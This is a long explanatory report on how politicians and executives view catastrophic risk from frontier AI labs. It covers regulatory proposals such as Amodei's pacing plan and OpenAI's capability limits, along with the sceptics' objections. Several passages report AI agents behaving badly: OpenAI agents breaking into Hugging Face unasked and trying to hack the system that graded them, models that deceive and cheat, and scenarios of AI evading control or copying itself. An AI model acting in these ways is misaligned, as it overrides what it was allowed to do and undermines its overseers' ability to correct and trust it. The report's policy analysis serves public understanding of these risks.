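# How political and business leaders perceive catastrophic risk from large technology companies

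## Who these leaders are, what they fear, and how their views become known

A handful of technology companies run the cloud computers, search engines, phones and social networks that much of the world's daily business depends on, and several of them now also build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For about a decade, politicians and business leaders have argued over whether such companies could cause a catastrophe. Most of the argument concerns the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

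At a United Nations Security Council discussion of AI in September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked governments for safeguards against the technology their own companies build, an unusual request from industry leaders. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the meeting the executives were right. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global institutions.

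### Whose views count

In this debate, an elite is a person whose office, wealth or position gives them direct influence over policy or a major company, such as a head of government, legislator, regulator or chief executive. A famous AI scientist with no such position is not an elite, although scientists often supply the arguments that leaders repeat.

Pollsters and researchers have measured the fears of other groups for some years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two commonly used results. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. In a poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global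 priority. The researchers were estimating how likely the danger is, while the voters were judging how much it matters, and neither result shows what political or business leaders think.

Leaders have powers that neither group has. A president can keep a country out of a treaty, and a chief executive can hold back an AI model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts consulted in an MIT-led study. They placed the most responsibility for AI risks on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they judged users and the general public the most exposed. If they are right, the people who can do the most about these risks are not the most exposed to them.

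Leaders also have more to gain or lose from what they say than researchers answering a survey, who gain little from one answer or another. A chief executive may be raising money, recruiting staff and seeking a regulator's support at the same time. A leader's stated fear is therefore weaker evidence of belief than a researcher's survey answer, though it is probably better evidence of what will happen next.

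### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but people differ widely on how large the harm must be. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a fairly low threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a lab's model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could have found elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal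 government.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about catastrophic harm, which in their study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to institutions on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Their threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's, and their threshold for financial loss is 100 times California's. An incident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but only "substantial" on the study's five-step scale, two steps below the top. Some forecasting tournaments have counted only events with around 800 million deaths. Leaders who disagree about whether AI is a catastrophic risk may therefore be thinking of different events.

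Existential risk is a narrower idea. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. In debates about AI, this usually means that humans either die out or permanently lose control over their future. A disaster that killed a million people would pass both of the thresholds above, but it would not be existential because humanity would still have a future.

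Leaders often blur the line between human extinction and the collapse of a way of life that survivors might rebuild. A speaker who warns of a threat to "civilization" could mean either, and few interviewers ask which.

### Four routes to harm

Loss of control, the danger Altman raised with the Security Council, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could happen without anyone meaning harm if a lab trains a model whose goals differ from what the lab intended, and nobody notices until the model is capable enough to deceive its overseers, break into other computers or copy itself.

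Misuse requires somebody who means harm. A person uses a company's product to write malware or design a pathogen, and the product supplies skill that the person lacked. Saeri and colleagues sort cases by whether the harm requires a human to use AI as a weapon. They concede that the categories overlap in practice, since an AI that helps make a bioweapon has both a malicious user and a dangerous ability.

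A company could also do enormous damage with products that work as designed, by contributing to concentration of power, in which a few companies or people gather economic, political or military leverage. In one version of this argument, which Saeri and colleagues relate, rulers and firms have always needed other people's labour, thought and consent, so workers can check their power by striking, customers by leaving and citizens by voting. If AI takes over the work, whoever owns it needs everyone else less, and those checks weaken. This kind of catastrophe might kill no one, so the study's scale includes the entrenchment of authoritarian rule as well as deaths and financial losses.

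Services that others depend on can fail even when no advanced AI is involved. If banks, hospitals and government departments rent computing from the same provider, one outage, faulty update or cyberattack can stop them all at once. Putting AI into payments or medical decisions adds another shared point of failure. There is less evidence on this route to catastrophe. The experts in the MIT-led study rated finance and insurance highly vulnerable to failures of AI systems, but assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply the underlying computing power. SB 53 does not address this kind of dependence or the concentration of power, because its definition of catastrophe covers only misuse and AI systems that act outside human control.

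Competition can push companies towards any of these outcomes. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, explained how to US state governors in July 2017, in remarks transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. He said companies build AI because they expect rivals to crush them if they don't, and their shareholders ask why they aren't going faster. Musk argued that no company can risk slowing down alone, so a regulator has to make all of them stop and check that the technology is safe. He added that governments normally regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened, which would be too late with AI.

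### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what anyone knows about leaders' fears comes from public speeches, interviews and testimony. These are dated and attributed, so others can hold speakers to what they said. But speakers choose their words for an audience, and often want something from it. The Associated Press reported that before Musk warned the governors about AI, he asked some of them to lift the state laws that stop Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. One appearance can therefore serve several purposes, though this doesn't show that the warning was insincere. If anything, Musk had some reason not to praise regulators while lobbying for less regulation of his own business.

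Leaders can also say different things to different audiences. In February 2025 Altman said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. Nineteen months later he asked the Security Council for safeguards. The two remarks could reflect a change of mind, or he may see no conflict between opposing more European rules and wanting worldwide controls on the most powerful systems.

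Reports of private meetings may show what leaders say when the public isn't listening, but they depend on whoever gives the account. In September 2023 the US Senate held a closed-door forum on AI. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) counted more than 60 senators there, along with some 20 leaders from technology and civil society, including Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said afterwards that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying that "Every single person raised their hands". Schumer wanted Congress to act, and a unanimous response helped his case. His question was also so broad that raising a hand committed nobody to any particular rule, and with more than 60 senators present,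 the leaders had little reason to expect their answers to stay private.

Anonymous sources are harder to weigh. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cites "a source familiar" in tracing a White House agreement of September 2026 to an idea Zuckerberg had during a state dinner. The account may be accurate, but it flatters Zuckerberg, and outsiders cannot check when he had the idea. Sometimes a report firmly establishes only that a meeting took place. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* revealed that the two men had dined together that month. This shows that Amodei had access to a president who had rejected his calls for safeguards, but not that the two agreed.

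Official statements, such as declarations, laws and company safety reports, commit an institution as well as a person. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems of control. This wording is the most that all of them would sign. Under the same text, countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach and may each act "as appropriate", so a government that feared catastrophe and a government that mainly feared missing out could both sign it. A signature also doesn't commit the next administration to the same belief.

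SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which gives them a reason not to play down the danger. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it requires them to publish, so even an honest document may omit the most informative parts.

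### From Musk's warning to the Security Council

In July 2017, Musk asked the governors to regulate AI before it did harm, an early case of a leading industrialist making this request of politicians. Morris (2017) described him as "unusually subdued" in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the signatories, along with the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. Meta's leaders did not sign. That September Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated the statement to the UN General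 Assembly. The United States and China both took part in the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November.

By early 2025, discussion had turned to competition. At an AI summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not.

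Alarm returned in September 2026 amid a furore over a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic, fearing that AI could escape human control (AFP, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Six days later President Donald Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House and said that they "have to self-police", according to Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the resulting accord as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. In November Canada's prime minister took the opposite view, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

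### Four views and five questions

Leaders' positions fall roughly into four views:

- Some executives say that their own companies are dangerous and ask for limits. Several of them want pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development, especially the use of AI to build stronger AI, without a general halt.
- Other leaders say that the danger is exaggerated and that regulation is the greater threat. Many of them suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to serve themselves.
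- A number of officials want the law to bind AI companies, or to stop them. They put little trust in voluntary commitments, the public promises that no law enforces.
- Another group fears the companies' power, and society's dependence on them, whether or not any AI system ever escapes control.

One person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei and Altman, who belong to the first group, also told the Security Council that no single company or country should hold the power that AI brings.

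The four camps disagree on five questions. The first is how many leaders share the fear, and the second is what produces it and what changes a leader's mind. The third is whether those who voice the fear mean it. Costly signals, which are acts that would be a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief, help answer this. The fourth is how the fear has affected regulation. The fifth is how it affects the legitimacy of AI companies, the general belief that their power and conduct are acceptable, when the people running them say that their products could end in disaster.

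## Executives who say their own companies are dangerous and ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, two months after the White House lunch, leaders of the main frontier labs called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects their statements. Dario Amodei asked Congress for a law that would slow every lab, including Anthropic. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI. In an interview that week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that "there is no path forward without regulation".

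### The argument in five steps

Amodei has published four essays on the subject in 2026, and his version of the argument is the most complete. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control, or people could misuse it, with catastrophic results.
2. If one company refuses to build it, competitors will build it anyway.
3. A careful company therefore does more good at the front of the field than it would by staying out.
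4. Even a careful company can't slow down much by itself, because its rivals would overtake it.
5. So only a law that binds all the labs can slow all of them.

The first step became easier to defend in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and that they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. They did little damage, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and more skill could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also doubts the safeguards. It says that current safety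 methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

AI is also improving faster, partly because it now does much of the work of building AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not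 reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

The second step depends on how close the competitors are. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". On that estimate, if Anthropic closed tomorrow, the world would gain a few months of extra time at most. In a statement that Lawfare reproduces, the company describes its existence as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

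The third step works only if one careful company can make the others more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders have only his word for this. The September White House accord is a better documented case. It encouraged all the labs to let outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic had committed to do earlier that month, but this does not mean that the other labs have adopted the practice.

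The fourth step answers the objection that these executives could slow down on their own. Landymore (2026) made this point sarcastically in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarking that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. Altman and Amodei reply that they can do a little alone, and both their companies say they have delayed work on new models this autumn. But a long delay by one lab would mostly change which lab is ahead. Safety also depends on the least careful company. Amodei argued that even if most labs behave perfectly, "all it takes is the defection of one company" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

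The last step is weaker than it looks, because the labs could in principle make a binding agreement among themselves. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked them in September to do this, with outside parties checking compliance, because AI might move faster than any legislature. Amodei answers that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. That support would not have to be a full statute, since governments could permit and police an agreement without writing all of its terms.

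AI company employees also pressed for such measures. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. About six weeks later, Amodei borrowed the employees' phrase for an essay that asked for an actual slowdown rather than just the ability to slow down.

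### How Amodei's demands grew during 2026

In January, Amodei's warnings were already severe but his demands were modest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January (Kahn, 2026), he warned that superhuman AI could do civilization-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He repeatedly described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. But he thought the right place to start was transparency legislation, which makes companies disclose their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

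By 10 June Amodei wanted government to be able to stop a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that he hadn't asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law might have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws, including California's SB 53. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, later convinced him that the cyber risks had arrived. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and risks from AI acting on its own perhaps soon after.

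Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's accompanying framework would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. It would also create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Amodei added that the most powerful AI might one day be more like nuclear material than an airliner, and would then need tougher rules.

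On 12 September he asked for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argues that current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn why they do so. He proposed that labs take in outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that the US seek whatever coordination it could get with authoritarian states, including China.

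Amodei's position has stayed fairly coherent, because each new demand follows new evidence. Its weakness is one Musk described to the governors in 2017, that rules made after the evidence arrives may come too late. Amodei partly admits this. In June he worried that the policies then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology, and by September he was asking for considerably stronger measures than he had in June.

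### The proposals of 30 November

In the second pacing essay Amodei sets out what a federal law on frontier AI should contain at a minimum:

- A company would assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, with the sensitive details going to independent evaluators or regulators.
- Government agencies, or private auditors with a government licence, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its use inside the company or its training.
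- Evaluators from outside would work inside each lab with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's staff. Without them, nobody outside a lab could tell whether it was keeping to the other rules.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.
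- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training is a large addition to the June plan, which concerned the deployment of finished models. It fits the danger better because a model could deceive its overseers or copy itself before any customer has used it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test at the time.

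Amodei also became firmer about the role of US states. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the June essay, Anthropic accepted a "surgical" form of preemption, a federal bar on state laws that cover the same ground. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

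Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a reactor's chain reaction from running away. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. The delay is short because a company could continue its research during the wait with its best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one. The result depends on the forecasting model, but if it's roughly right, the wait would provide between a sixth and a third of the "extra year or two" that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

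Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own, which Amodei calls a first small step. In Gould and Bostock's model, this wait gains 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading the new essay. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. Amodei says stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

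### What the other executives want

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. VandeHei and Allen quote the main reason, which is that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI's plan could therefore block a model for being too capable even if it behaved perfectly, whereas Amodei's audits would let a very powerful model through if it passed the safety tests, subject to whatever limit the law set on the pace of progress.

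A limit of this kind needs a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and Constantin quotes the company calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is easy to compute and probably hard to dispute, but it compares models with each other and doesn't by itself show how a model compares with people. It is also a poor measure of misuse risk, because two models with the same score could differ a good deal in their knowledge of pathogens. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They don't say where that point lies, who would check that labs stay below it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

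Altman was more definite about enforcement on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He asked for a new federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. The November memo covers more extreme dangers but does not propose such an agency. OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan specified preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the regime would need.

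Hassabis prefers to work through standards and agreements between governments. In July he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). In November he endorsed a statement by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants nations to rally behind one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Few labs, if any, would disagree with that principle, but it doesn't settle how much AI may contribute to building its successor. A day before Hassabis spoke, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, as Constantin noted.

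OpenAI has a similar difficulty. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, gives the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. Amodei would add a mandatory 60-day delay to that loop. The positions may be compatible, but the delay would affect a lab whose main project is automated research more than most.

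Musk and Suleyman have said less. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours of the September essay and that Musk and Hassabis backed its direction. Musk's support is consistent with his 2017 warning to the governors, but it doesn't commit him to blocking powers or waiting periods. Suleyman favours regulation in his remark but doesn't specify which kind.

The executives agree that limits are necessary but disagree about who should set them. Amodei would give government the final say, but only through a defined process, because he fears political favouritism and thinks that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with this technology unchecked. Altman and Brockman would rely on an agreement among the labs, although they say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave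 Karpf (2026) objects to giving executives so large a role in the decision. He notes that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A rule that held every lab to the same pace would tend to preserve the leader's position, and critics such as the presidential adviser David Sacks call Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Such a rule could still be good, but the leading company is a poor judge of the point at which every lab should slow down.

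### How far "someone worse would build it" can go

Without the second and third steps, the natural response to the first would be to stop. The position therefore depends on the race argument, which assumes that rivals are close behind, that they are less careful, and that the careful company's presence doesn't make them much more reckless. If rivals were far behind, the world would gain a lot of time from the careful company's absence.

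The first assumption is probably true, at least among American labs, though they are close together partly because each has been chasing the others. The second is harder to judge. Amodei himself says that less severe incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Even if Anthropic is the most careful lab, the difference may be too small to support the argument.

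Amodei partly accepts the third problem. He writes that leading the field gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds them up. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has drawn its rivals into two races, one towards safety practices that he considers inadequate and another towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works to some extent.

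A careful company can raise the risk of catastrophe by joining a race, even if it is safer than its rival was before the race began. Suppose that the rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it has no competition, that the careful company has a 10% chance, and that only the first to build the technology matters. If the careful company joins and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls only if the rival's chance stays below 30%. Above that, joining makes the world more dangerous. Nobody knows the true numbers, but a rival that cuts its testing short to keep up could plausibly exceed the threshold.

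The industry's history also suggests some caution. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in litigation, Altman reasoned that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared that it didn't take the dangers seriously enough, according to Lawfare, and co-founded Anthropic. Both groups may have been right about the company they distrusted, but they also added competitors to the race to develop AI.

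By itself, the argument that "someone worse would build it" would excuse almost anything, including a chemist making nerve gas for a buyer who had other suppliers. Amodei and Altman both set limits on it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These promises are hard to reconcile with the race argument, since a worse rival would presumably continue after they stopped. They make sense only if some projects are wrong even when someone else would do them. Neither company has said publicly what evidence would convince it to stop.

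A strong law would also remove one of Anthropic's justifications for building dangerous models, because OpenAI and every other American lab would have to follow the same rules. The remaining justification would be competition from China. Amodei proposes protecting America's lead by other means, with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better security against the theft of models. The better these measures work, the more American companies can slow down without losing that lead, and the weaker their case for hurrying.

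## Leaders who say the danger is exaggerated and regulation is the greater threat

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump dismissed the new warnings during a visit to Ireland. He said "a lot of negative forces" were raising dangers that would never come about. He cared about the race, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). The same weekend David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI czar until March, told the labs to slow themselves down if they were so worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same point on television.

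Leaders who hold this view tend to combine four arguments: the predicted harms are speculative, slowing down would give China the lead, the cost of new rules would entrench the largest labs, and existing law and self-regulation are enough. Each argument rests on different facts, so it's possible to accept one and reject the others.

### Uncertain harms and certain costs

Trump dismisses the danger most bluntly. In mid-September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as ABC News reported in *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). At the UN on 22 September he said that the people now predicting death by AI had earlier predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, traces this to a 2018 UN report, but that report was about warming beyond 1.5°C and didn't forecast that everyone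 would die. Trump's comparison also leaves out that the people raising the alarm in September included the heads of the companies that sell AI. Sacks was milder, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended this position at much greater length in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that fearing AI will decide to kill people is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no more desire to kill than a toaster. He also complained that those who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when the danger is close. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could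 have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

Regulation looks like the greater threat to these leaders because the catastrophe is a forecast, whereas a delay would hurt existing patients who could have had a new drug sooner.

Some invented numbers show how much the argument has to assume. If advanced AI will save a million lives a year once it arrives, then a law that delays it by 126 days, the figure Gould and Bostock's model gave for a 60-day waiting period, means about 345,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. If the danger is the death of all eight billion people, the delay is still worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability by more than about one in 23,000. Andreessen therefore has to show that the delay would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, not just that a catastrophe is unlikely. He could answer that anybody can make up a chance of one in 23,000,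 for AI or anything else, and that a government acting on such numbers would never permit a new technology. This worry seems fair to methodical sceptics and believers alike, and it makes his demand for testable claims the best part of the essay.

The demand was harder to meet in 2023, as Amodei admits, but there is more evidence now. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, which a toaster would not do. Whether they "wanted" anything matters little, since a chess program can beat people without wanting to. But the attack did little damage, and Borenstein reports that a UN science report published in September found only a slight, though real, potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. A sceptic can reasonably point out that the potential is slight, but calling the danger a "hoax" is much harder to defend.

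Andreessen has a financial interest, since his firm makes money when young AI companies grow quickly. Trump's interest is mostly political. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credited his administration with unleashing "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI", and a slowdown would put that record at risk.

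### The race with China

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Johnson said in September 2026 that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. The US government also makes an economic argument on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, where it says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards" and collect the rewards.

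These leaders reason roughly that AI will bring large military and economic advantages to whichever country leads. Because American law does not bind Chinese companies, they think a strict American law would do little to slow AI worldwide and would mainly change which country gets it first. If that country's government had less regard for safety or freedom, the law would have made the world more dangerous. Amodei accepts a good deal of this argument, which is why he wants export controls on chips as well as a limit on how fast AI is developed.

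The argument's strength depends on the size of the American lead, for which Trump and Johnson gave no figure. A law that causes a 126-day delay would still leave the United States about eight months ahead if its lead is a year, but would eliminate a three-month lead. Johnson was also arguing against a moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants and Amodei opposes, so his argument is stronger against Sanders's proposal than against a 60-day wait.

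The China argument also rests on the assumption that winning is safe. If the first superintelligent system escapes human control, it will matter very little which country built it. Someone who thinks this is likely will believe nobody should want to win the race, while those who consider the danger a hoax will see no reason to hesitate. The China argument therefore depends partly on the first one, although its supporters often present it as a reason to press on whatever the risks are.

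The administration's conduct raises doubts about how much it fears losing the AI race to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. A government that saw the race as decisive might have blocked the sales, though supporters reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. In September 2026 Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, after which the White House talked up progress on AI. If the two governments can make progress together, it's less obvious that China would race ahead if America slowed down. China already regulates its AI companies and requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but those rules are largely about political content and do little to slow the technology.

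On 28 September Johnson made the stranger claim that fears about AI were a Chinese psychological operation and politically motivated, ABC News reported. China would gain if only American labs slowed down. But Amodei, the most prominent person asking for a slowdown, also wants to cut China off from advanced chips, which would be an odd request from someone serving Chinese interests. Johnson had political reasons of his own to avoid a vote, since midterm elections were weeks away and his party was divided. Basu notes that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was investigating AI's "existential risk", while Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that development must slow down.

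### How safety rules could favour the largest labs

In his 2023 essay Andreessen explained regulatory capture with a story from economics about "Baptists and bootleggers". When America banned alcohol in 1920, Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because it closed down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation left the market to a few "government-blessed AI vendors". The argument doesn't require anybody to lie, because a lab's leader could believe a warning and still end up with a law that benefits the lab.

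Vance made a similar point in Paris, saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it". Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. After Amodei published his proposals on 30 November 2026, Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, saying "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

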